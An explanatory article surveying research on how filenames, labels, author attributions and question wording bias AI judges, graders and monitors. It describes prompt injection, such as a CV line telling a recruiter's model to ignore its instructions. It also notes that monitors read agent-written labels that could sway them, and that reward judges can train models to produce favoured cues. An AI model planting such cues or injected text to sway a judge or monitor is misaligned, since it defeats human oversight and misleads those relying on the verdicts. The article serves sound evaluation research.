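# How labels, filenames and framing in the material affect the verdicts of AI judges and monitors

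## How can a label or filename suggest a verdict to an AI judge?

An AI judge is a language model used to score, compare or classify material. Teachers and benchmark builders use such judges to grade answers, AI developers use them to steer training, and organisations use them to review code, papers and the conduct of other AI systems. The material usually comes with other information attached. An essay comes in a named file, a paper has a title and a list of authors, a program contains its programmers' comments, and any of them may have an earlier grade at the top. A file named "buggy_version.py" suggests that the code is faulty before the judge has read any of it. Such a hint is a cue, which is a part of the material that suggests a verdict without changing the substance being judged.

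### What the judge receives

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates more tokens, one at a time. To turn a model into a judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, usually a rubric (a scoring guide), and the artifact, which is everything the judge is given to evaluate, including names and notes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single response an absolute score, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses. In reference-guided scoring, it rates a response against a model answer, which helps with factual questions the judge may not be able to answer reliably itself. A monitor is an AI judge whose task is to flag harmful, unsafe or unauthorised actions by an AI system. It typically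 returns a flag or a suspicion score.

Judge prompts are often short. Under one prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge must rate a response from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and return a single integer without explanation. The prompt has no rule for a name or note that comes with the response.

Some developers separate the parts of the prompt with tags. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, puts the question, the answer and a single criterion in separate pairs of tags, and the judge returns an integer from 0 to 4. Tags help, but they are only more text in the same sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between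 instructions and data, and predicts the next token from all the text so far.

A judge therefore generates its score as a continuation of all the text before it. If that text includes the filename, the filename can shift the probability of each possible score, whether or not the developer considers it part of the essay. Sometimes the filename doesn't reach the model. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had to paste the filenames into the text because the service that passed his files to the models removed the names.

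How much a shifted verdict matters depends on what people do with it. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge grades one student's mathematical solution against a reference answer and makes fine decisions about partial credit, so a small nudge can change the mark. AI peer review happens on a larger scale. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of AAAI-26, a major AI conference, received one clearly labelled AI review. Software teams also use models to check proposed code changes for bugs.

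AI judges are also used in training, where they are less visible and their errors can spread further. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards some of a model's outputs, which makes similar outputs more likely. *DEEPRUBRIC* divides the judge's 0–4 score by four and feeds the result into the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run of this kind on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The judge cost about $12 over 50 training steps. At the best of ten checkpoints, 30 of 81 validation answers met every criterion, up from 21 before training. If the judge gives extra credit for a cue, training can teach the model to produce that cue.

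In monitoring, the monitor reads a record of what an agent did, and the agent itself wrote much of that record, including many of the labels, such as file names, comments and descriptions of its own commands.

### Presupposition

A phrase can convey something without stating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) defines presupposition as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, rather than as the main content of what they say. Someone who says "China has stopped stockpiling metals" makes a claim about the present and takes for granted that China used to stockpile them. The word "stopped" triggers this presupposition. Other triggers include definite descriptions ("the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago"), verbs such as "know", time clauses with "after", and names.

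The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" and "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" both imply that China stockpiled metals in the past. Ordinary consequences don't pass this test. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies that somebody stole the tarts and that the knave did something illegal, but "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" implies only that somebody stole them. Negation alone can mislead, so the encyclopedia advises also trying questions, "if" and "maybe". "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not.

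The test carries over to labels, although a filename has to go into a sentence first. These examples are invented:

| Place | Cue | Negated sentence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filename | buggy_version.py | "Do not open the buggy version." | There is a buggy version. |
| Title | "Why the Reading Programme Failed" | "The report does not explain why the reading programme failed." | The programme failed. |
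| Author line | "J. Marsh, resitting after the plagiarism finding" | "J. Marsh is not resitting after the plagiarism finding." | There was a plagiarism finding. |
| Code comment | "The security team knows this input is safe" | "The security team does not know this input is safe." | The input is safe. |

To accept the filename, a reader has to accept both that a buggy version exists and that this file is it, which is slightly more than the table shows. A bare author line such as "By Claude" presupposes hardly more than that Claude exists. It is still a cue, but any opinion about quality has to come from what the judge associates with the name.

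Human listeners tend to accept presuppositions without questioning them. Someone who hears about "Fred's sister" for the first time does not usually ask whether Fred has a sister, but assumes he does. Linguists call this accommodation. It works best when the new information is uncontroversial and easy to connect with what the listener already accepts. Software bugs are common, so a presupposed bug is about as easy to accept as a presupposed sister.

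Language models have a similar weakness, at least when the presupposition comes from a user. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned each of roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. They tested 2025-generation models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering, the models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the request was most insistent. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11%.

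This is indirect evidence about judges, because some of the agreement at the top level may be obedience to the user's demand for an article supporting the claim, and a filename contains no such demand. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model will check what a phrase takes for granted just because it has room to reason.

### Presupposing, asserting and ordering

The person who labels an essay can push an AI judge toward a low mark in different ways. They can save it as "failed_draft.md", which takes for granted that it failed. They can add a note at the top, "This essay does not meet the standard for a pass", which states the failure openly and gives the judge a claim to check against the text. Or they can write "Give this essay a fail", which orders the judge to return that verdict.

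Orders of this kind are called prompt injection, which is text inside the material that the model treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a candidate whose CV will be scored by a recruiter's model, and who hides a line in it telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. David C doubts that developers will ever fully fix this vulnerability, because the model receives commands and data through the same channel.

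Presuppositions and assertions reach the judge through the same stream of text as injected commands, but they don't require an attacker. A programmer might name a file "old_broken_parser.py" to keep a folder tidy, and an author signs a paper by convention. Defences against injection may not help, since there is no command to detect. A judge could refuse every instruction in the artifact and still give "failed_draft.md" a lower score because of its name.

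The boundary between an assertion and an instruction is not always sharp. "Approved by the safety team" is worded as an assertion, but its writer may well intend it as "do not flag this". In practice, the cases differ in whether the judge is following an instruction or changing its estimate of the work, and a single verdict seldom shows which.

### The label swap

An AI judge may give "failed_draft.md" a low score because of the filename or because the draft is bad. To separate these causes, researchers use a label swap, in which they keep the content identical, change only the label or filename, and compare the verdicts.

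Suppose that a judge scores the same essay from 0 to 10, twenty times under the filename "essay_strong.md" and twenty times under "essay_weak.md". The mean scores are 6.8 and 6.1, respectively. The essay's quality cannot explain the 0.7-point gap, because the text is identical each time.

A gap of 0.7 between two single scores might be due to chance, because judges often give slightly different scores when they see the same prompt again. If single scores in this example have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.57 (0.4 × √2), so a gap of 0.7 would be unremarkable. The difference between two means of twenty scores each has a standard error of about 0.13 (0.4 × √(2/20)), so the same gap would be more than five times the standard error.

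The two means also don't show how much each filename changed the score. Measuring that requires a blind condition, in which the judge sees no cue. If the essay averages 6.7 without a filename, then "weak" lowered the score by 0.6 points and "strong" raised it by only 0.1. The blind score is a baseline, not the essay's true worth, because a judge can be too harsh or too generous even without a label.

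The design is older than AI judges, and Popov traces it to experiments on people. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on CVs and found that recruiters responded to some names more than to others. In 2022, Huber and colleagues found that referees thought better of the same paper, even of how clearly it was written, when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

### Cues in the artifact and the wording of the question

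The wording of a question can lead a judge, just as a label can. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the material the same and asked each question in a positive and a negative form, such as "Is the following text toxic?" and "Is the following text non-toxic?" A consistent judge that answers yes to one must answer no to the other.

They ran 14 judges on four tasks. Three tasks had 1,000 items each and covered the truth of answers, the toxicity of comments and the grammar of sentences. The fourth was jailbreak detection, with 300 items, where the judge decides whether a response gives concrete help towards a forbidden goal. They measured inconsistency as the share of items on which a judge says yes to both forms or no to both.

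No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini did best, contradicting itself on 5.7% of items on average across the tasks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5 and 66% for LLaMA 3.2 1B, a very small model. Randomness explains little of this, because GPT-5-mini's answers disagreed on only 0.8% of items when the researchers gave it the same prompt three times. Larger models were mostly more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of toxicity items and 4% of grammar items.

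The contradictions also lean toward yes or toward no, depending on the model. Since each item calls for one yes and one no, a consistent judge says yes exactly half the time, whatever the right answers are. Hwang and colleagues measure how far a judge's share of yeses is from half, which equals half the difference between the share of double yeses and the share of double noes. LLaMA 3.3 70B was 2.4 percentage points above half, so it gave nearly five more double yeses than double noes per hundred items. GPT-5 was 1.4 points below half, so it gave almost three more double noes than double yeses per hundred.

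In one jailbreak item, the forbidden goal was a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 answered yes both when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance and when asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance. Each rationale (the explanation a judge writes for its verdict) seems plausible on its own. The first pointed to the response's specific design elements, and the second called the description generic and high-level.

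These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026. Some of the contradictions may also have occurred because the models misread a "not", rather than because the suggested answer swayed them, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

Question wording and artifact cues call for different remedies. The developer writes the question, can test several versions, and applies the same one to every essay. A filename or an author's name differs from one essay to the next and usually comes from whoever submitted the work, so it can make the judge rate one essay above another of equal quality. A label swap therefore has to hold the question fixed, or its result will mix the two effects. It also has to control for other known faults of AI judges. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists position bias, where the order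 of the answers affects the choice, and length bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

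## Does a filename alone change the score?

A filename alone can change the score, usually by 0.1 or 0.2 points out of 10 and occasionally by much more. The most direct evidence comes from two label swaps that Popov ran in autumn 2026 on three current models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Four texts under six names

For the first study, Popov used four English texts that he had written without AI help and never put online. They were an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a 340-word exam answer on Cournot competition (a textbook model of rival firms) and a passage from a planned popular book. He picked them partly because they were not very good, which left room for the judges to score them higher.

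Each text went to the judges as "Document.md" and under five filenames that suggested an author: "Document_from_Sergey.md" and versions with Chen, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in place of Sergey. The judges were asked to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and return only the number. Every request opened a new conversation. The experiment repeated each combination 152 times, a number chosen after a pilot on a fourth model, and produced 10,944 scores for about $36.

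Popov registered his comparisons in advance, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant after he corrected for running so many tests. Some of them pool several filenames, which makes them awkward to read side by side. Worked back to single filenames, they imply these average shifts from the plain "Document.md":

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Judge's own AI family | Rival AI families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
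| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Sol and Gemini scored the text higher under a human name and lower under an AI name. Sonnet scored it higher under any name than under the plain filename, but no higher under AI names than under the human name, "Sergey". Popov interprets his results as a preference by Sonnet for AI names over human ones, because its scores for AI names were 0.12 above its human average, but that average combines "Sergey" with the lower-scoring plain filename.

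No judge clearly favoured its own family either. Gemini scored its own label 0.05 above the rival labels, while Sol and Sonnet scored theirs 0.04 and 0.10 below.

The margins of error are mostly one or two hundredths of a point, but they only cover the randomness of the scores on these four texts, not how much the averages might change with other texts. This matters most for Sonnet's +0.28 for rival labels, the largest average in the study, which combines +0.77 on the chess text and +0.52 on the book passage with −0.11 on the assignment and −0.07 on the exam answer.

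### Small on the scale, larger among the marks

The judges used only part of the ten-point scale. All 10,944 marks lie between 2.5 and 6.8, and Sol's range from 4.6 to 6.5. A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 is 1–2% of the full scale but a larger share of the range the judges used. The 0.12 that a human name adds to Sol's marks is about 6% of the distance between its lowest and highest mark, and could easily reverse the order of two texts of similar quality.

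The extremes are more worrying. On the book passage, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring filenames was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Sonnet. Sonnet's gap was 44% of the 1.9-point difference between its average scores for the best and worst of the four texts.

The average can also shift because some marks change a lot while the rest stay the same. Sonnet tends to give the same few marks, and 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8 made up 76% of its replies. If a filename turned 28 of every 100 marks of 3.5 into 4.5 and left the other 72 alone, their average would rise by 0.28, but an essay marked only once would gain either a whole point or nothing.

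### Persistent and document-specific bias

Popov included "Chen" to test for a penalty against Asian names. On average, Gemini scored the "Chen" files 0.05 points below the "Sergey" files, which looks negligible. The four texts separately look quite different:

| Text | "Chen" minus "Sergey", Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|
| Exam answer | +0.24 |
| Chess overview | +0.01 |
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 |
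| Book passage | −0.35 |

The average effect of the label across all documents, −0.05, is the persistent bias. Subtracting it from the effect on each text leaves the document-specific bias, which is about +0.29 for the exam answer and −0.30 for the book passage. Chance is unlikely to explain these biases, since the standard errors on the individual texts are 0.02 to 0.04. Popov leaves the cause to future research. The comparison uses only one name on each side, so it can't show how Gemini treats Asian names in general.

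Adding 0.05 points to every "Chen" file would not correct Gemini's scores, because the filename's effect varies between texts. The addition would barely help the book passage and would increase the exam answer's unearned advantage from 0.24 to 0.29. An audit that looked only at the average might miss the problem. Sol's average difference between the two names was almost zero, but "Chen" gained 0.07 on the assignment and lost 0.08 on the book passage.

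Popov calculated how much of the variance in label effects is persistent rather than document-specific. For Sonnet, the standard deviation was 0.11 for persistent effects and 0.22 for document-specific ones. In terms of variance, which is the standard deviation squared, the persistent part is roughly 0.012 out of 0.060, or a fifth. The same calculation gave 57% for Sol and 62% for Gemini. But four texts are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Sonnet's 95% interval runs from about 10% to 88%, and a second estimation method gave it a share of −7.5%, which is impossible for a proportion.

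### Ninety AI-written texts

The second study used 90 texts instead of four. Popov wrote 30 briefs, ten each for academic texts, general essays and reports, on subjects such as eigenvalues and espresso. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote a text for every brief. He kept the six filenames and added two, one ending in "_v2" and one in "_from_Catherine". The same three judges each scored every text 12 times under each filename, for a total of 25,920 scores.

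This time all three judges agreed on the direction. They scored texts with AI labels 0.11 to 0.13 points below the same texts with human names:

| Judge | AI labels minus human names | Briefs on which AI labels scored lower | Persistent share of label variance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.11 | 30 of 30 | 64% (59–70%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.12 | 26 of 30 | 18% (13–26%) |
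| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.13 | 30 of 30 | 63% (58–69%) |

These averages are better evidence than those of the first study, because their margins of error reflect how the effect varied across 30 briefs. They also suggest that the first study found no difference between human and AI names for Sonnet partly because of the texts it used. The effect of a label varies so much between documents that an average over four could depend heavily on which four were chosen.

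The persistent shares were close to those from the human-written texts, and the estimates are now much more precise. Popov concludes that the document-specific bias is at least as large as the persistent bias. His figures support this for Sonnet, where more than four-fifths of the variance is document-specific, but not for Sol and Gemini, where the share is a little over a third. Someone who knows a text's filename can therefore make a fair guess at how Sol's score will shift, but not at how Sonnet's will.

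Sonnet's 18% is compatible with its lower scores for AI labels on 26 of 30 briefs because each brief's result averages over three texts, three AI labels and three human names. This averaging removes much of the variation that an individual author would experience.

The second study also separated a judge's response to a label from its response to the writing. Under the plain filename, Gemini scored texts by Google's model 0.55 points higher than its general severity and the texts' general quality would predict. Sol scored texts by OpenAI's model 0.34 higher, and Sonnet scored texts by Anthropic's model 0.28 lower. The label in the filename added little. When a text came from the judge's own family, labeling it correctly rather than as a rival's raised its score by 0.16 for Gemini and 0.02 for Sol. Sonnet's difference of 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero.

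Even Gemini's 0.16 may not reflect a preference for its own family, because Gemini may have learned from its training data that Gemini writes well. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that an experiment with real model names cannot distinguish self-preference from the effect of a model's reputation.

### When the file is uploaded

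In both studies, the filename reached the judges through a relay service, as a line of text in the prompt. Many users upload files instead, or let a model open them with a tool. Popov checked whether this matters with one judge, Sonnet, and one text, the exam answer:

| How the exam answer reached Sonnet | Plain filename | "Claude" filename | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, through the relay service | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
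| In the prompt, with Claude Opus launching Sonnet | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file, with Claude Opus launching Sonnet | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

A large advantage for the "Claude" label vanished in the second set-up and became a disadvantage in the third. The plain file's mark rose by two points between the first set-up and the second, a larger rise than any filename produced in the first study. Popov attributes it to differences in the surrounding software, tools and context. The check used only one text and one judge, so it cannot establish which way the effect usually goes when people upload files. But it does show that his averages describe filenames in a prompt, and that the effect may differ in size or even direction in another set-up.

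The task was also narrow. The judges scored only the quality of writing, which is largely a matter of taste, and they had no rubric and returned only a number. A judge that checks whether a proof is valid has clearer criteria. A detailed rubric or room to reason might shrink the effect, but these studies tested neither.

None of the filenames stated a verdict either. "Document_from_Chen.md" attributes the text to Chen without indicating its quality, whereas "failed_draft.md" would label the text a failure.

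### Names that state a verdict

Names of that kind can have a strong effect, according to *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026). Malacaria and Zhang gave leading language models seven cyberattack scenarios, including ransomware and the compromise of a software supplier. Each scenario was presented as an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker could take to reach the target. The models chose a set of defences within a budget, then evaluated their own and other strategies.

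Writing quality has no agreed correct score, but the researchers could calculate one for defence strategies. They defined a strategy's risk as the attacker's chance of success along the best remaining path, and used a solver to find the set of defences that minimises it. They therefore knew which strategies were poor, at least under the assumptions of their model. When they relabelled a poor strategy "optimal", the judges rated it far higher and could rank it above strong strategies.

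Malacaria and Zhang changed the name of a strategy, not a file, so their result doesn't show how large the effect of a file called "optimal_plan.md" would be. Still, that filename would show the judge the same word. Their experiment is also closer than Popov's to the "buggy_version.py" case, because in both the name contains a claim about what the judge has to decide.

### Answer keys left in filenames

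A verdict in a filename can also be correct. People who build test sets have to record which items are good and which are bad, and the filename is a convenient place to do it. If the judge sees the filename, it has the correct answer before it evaluates the item.

*CrossVul* (Nikitopoulos, Dritsa and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset whose filenames show which files are vulnerable. It contains 27,476 source code files from 1,675 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Half of the files contain a known security vulnerability and the other half are the repaired versions. Every filename begins with "bad" or "good", followed by a number for the code change and a number for the file, so "bad_59_3" is the vulnerable version of "good_59_3". The full path also shows what kind of flaw to look for, because each top-level folder carries the standard identifier for a type of vulnerability,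 such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

The scheme is sensible because it keeps the pairs together and prevents two files from having the same name when researchers merge folders. The names don't affect a program that learns only from the files' contents, but they are available to an AI agent that lists a folder and opens the files one by one, or to a judge whose prompt includes the path. The danger is plausible for CrossVul, but there seems to be no published case of its filenames reaching an AI judge.

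Unlike in Popov's experiments, the label would make the judge look better than it is. A judge that correctly classifies 70% of the files from the code alone would get 79% right if it followed the filename on three files in ten and read the code on the rest (30% + 0.7 × 70%). With the "good" and "bad" prefixes swapped, it would get 49%. A company that chose the judge for its 79% score would get only 70% on its own code, where nobody has named the files by their flaws.

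Renaming files does not always hide the answer, because function names in the code can also reveal it. In Juliet, a widely used collection of test programs with known flaws, the vulnerable functions have names such as "bad()" and the repaired ones names such as "good()", often in the same file. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which presents a language model specialised in finding vulnerabilities, removed these clues. In the C and C++ programs, it removed all comments, gave the telltale functions random names, and deleted vulnerability identifiers and the words "good" and "bad" from variables and printed messages. In the Java programs, it replaced such names and messages with random strings of seven characters.

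## Does it matter who the judge is told wrote the text?

It often does. The effect ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to a complete reversal of the verdict. Popov only hinted at an author through filenames, but other researchers have told the judge outright that the author was a human, a machine, an expert, a famous professor, a citizen of China, or the judge itself.

### Nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, asked four models to write short statements on 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the sovereignty of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, a model from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

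The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement, as a percentage, under ten conditions. One condition was blind. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from France, China or the USA, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. The models produced 192,000 ratings in total.

In the blind condition, average agreement was mostly above 90%, so a label could lower a rating much more than it could raise one. The study's preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, reports that all four models agreed less when told the author was "a person from China". DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by an average of 6.2 points compared with the blind condition. On international politics, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2 and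 o3-mini's by 2.6, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant. Those three topics made up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop (24.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1 of the 6.2 points).

One statement, written by Grok 2, argued that Taiwan should be recognised as a sovereign state because of its democratic values and right to self-determination. DeepSeek gave it 85% when told the author was "a person", with the caveat that it passed over the complexities of the One-China policy, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. When told the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek gave the same statement 0%. In its explanation, it rejected the statement for contradicting the One-China principle, and its reasoning included the point that a Chinese person would be expected to support that principle. According to the University of Zurich's article on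 the published study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, DeepSeek's scores on topics like this fell by up to 75%, somewhat less than in the preprint's example.

Germani and Spitale doubt that this is hostility towards Chinese people. They think the model works out what view the supposed author ought to hold, and then marks the statement against that view. Several of their other results fit this explanation:

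- Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because it did not match the American system.
- DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of press freedom 95% from "a person" and 20% from "a person from China".
- On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.
- On Gaza, the Chinese label raised DeepSeek's agreement by 1.2 points and the American label lowered it by 1.5.

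General hostility should have lowered the ratings on the environment and Gaza too. But Germani and Spitale also consider another explanation, that developers may have trained the models to repeat official positions on sensitive subjects, and their data can't rule it out. DeepSeek gave two statements supporting Taiwan's independence 50% when it wasn't told who wrote them and 0% when told that DeepSeek had, which either explanation would predict.

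The wording of the question may also have made the effect larger. The answer to "How far do you agree?" depends on whose point of view the judge takes, and the label suggests one. A judge asked whether the statement was well argued would have less reason to consider Beijing's policy, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Humans, machines, experts and dates

The same study found that labelling the author as human or AI made only a tiny difference. Compared with naming no author, the label "an LLM" lowered Mistral's agreement by 0.85 points, DeepSeek's by 0.53 and Grok 2's by 0.34, and raised o3-mini's by 0.60.

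The effects look much larger when a judge has to choose between two texts. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing test set. The researchers added a sentence about each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", and asked the models to pick the better one. Then they swapped the labels and asked again.

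The verdict shift is how much more often the judge picked the first text when it had the more favourable label than when the second text did. GPT-4o picked the first explanation in 72 of 100 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950. It picked the first in 42 when the dates were swapped, so the verdict shift was 30 percentage points.

| Label preferred | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
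|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The smallest shifts are weak evidence individually. A shift of 4 could come from four changed verdicts, and four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Both judges favored the "human" label over "AI" and "AI" over "unknown" on both kinds of text, which is stronger evidence. "Expert" ranks first based on a single comparison with one judge.

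These figures can also understate how many verdicts changed. If ten verdicts changed in favour of the human label and six changed against it, the shift would be 4, even though 16 verdicts changed. And since each swap changes both labels, the shift doesn't show whether "2025" helped one text or "1950" hurt the other.

In a follow-up, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. On the short stories, they found these shifts:

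| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

A shift of 74 points means the label, not the story, decided about three-quarters of Qwen's choices. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations. This makes sense if labels matter more when the text gives the judge less evidence of quality, since a judge can't check a story for errors the way it can check an explanation.

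The judges also tended to prefer older authors, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories. Gender hardly mattered, with shifts between 6 points towards women and 4 towards men. The shifts for "Black" and "White" were also small and inconsistent, at 8 points or less. The experiment doesn't show why gender and race had so little effect. Perhaps developers have trained models specifically against sexism and racism. "Uneducated" is also much closer than "female" to an opinion about how well someone writes.

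All six judges are old by late-2026 standards, and Claude 3 Haiku was a small model even when it was new. Current models may well show smaller shifts. But the preference for human authors has persisted. All three 2026 models in Popov's second study gave lower scores to texts with AI names in their filenames.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

An AI judge may give its own essay a high mark because it favors its own style, because the essay is good, or because it has been told that the essay is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an experiment by Chae and colleagues that separates these explanations by removing the writing altogether.

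In one experiment, ten models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it would find most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections in total. No model wrote a story, so there was no prose style to recognise. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

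All ten models then scored all 300 selections blind, from 1 to 7, for originality, depth, coherence and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the following model:

score = baseline + β × (1 if the selection is the judge's own, otherwise 0) + judge effect + selector effect + selection effect

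The judge effect accounts for how harsh or generous each judge is, the selector effect for how well each model chooses, and the selection effect for repeated scoring of the same selection. With these controlled for, β measures self-preference.

With all ten judges, the self-preference estimate (β) was 0.18. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores and so barely distinguished good selections from bad. Because this result depended on dropping two judges, the researchers also analysed all ten, letting self-preference vary between them, and again found no significant average self-preference. The judges differed widely, however, so some may still favour or undervalue their own selections.

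The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections that it had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The researchers showed the judge each selection separately, once labelled as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". No label named a model, so reputation could not affect the result.

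| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled the judge's own | Average score when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges scored selections higher than they had blind when told the selections were their own, and lower when told they were another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed their scores only for the label "your own", which raised them. GPT-5.5 changed its scores only for "another language model", which lowered them by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

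Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Telling the judge that a proposal was its own raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 on a scale of 1 to 10, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. One guess is that the "own" label brings in a stereotype of AI proposals as original but impractical, although the judge was told under both labels that the author was an AI.

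Germani and Spitale found almost the opposite. Three of their four models agreed less with a statement when told they had written it, and the fourth, o3-mini, agreed slightly more. Some topics were exceptions. On the origin of COVID-19, for example, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% for statements labelled as its own and 94.8% for those labelled as Grok 2's or o3-mini's.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Germani and Spitale identified the author by the model's name, so a label such as "DeepSeek Reasoner" also suggested a nationality and a reputation. They used models about a year older and measured agreement, which was already close to its maximum, whereas Chae and colleagues measured quality in the middle of the scale. Popov's filenames also included the models' names, and his judges showed no clear preference for their own model families. So the words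 "your own" seem to raise scores more reliably than the judge's name does.

### Famous names and universities in peer review

In single-blind peer review, the reviewer knows who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who reviewed it. AI reviewers may also know who wrote a paper whenever they receive it with its title page.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) tested this on 330 economics papers. Four models rated each paper by the standard of the top five economics journals, with the authors' names and institutions either hidden or replaced. These are the changes in the rating compared with a blind submission:

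| Cue | GPT | Claude | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Random male name | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Random female name | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Famous names affected scores from GPT, Gemma and LLaMA much more than ordinary names did. Prominent women's names also raised scores, by 0.29 points with GPT, 0.35 with Gemma and 0.18 with LLaMA. Claude gave no measurable bonus for a famous man's name but did give one for MIT, so a test that used only people's names would have missed part of its bias.

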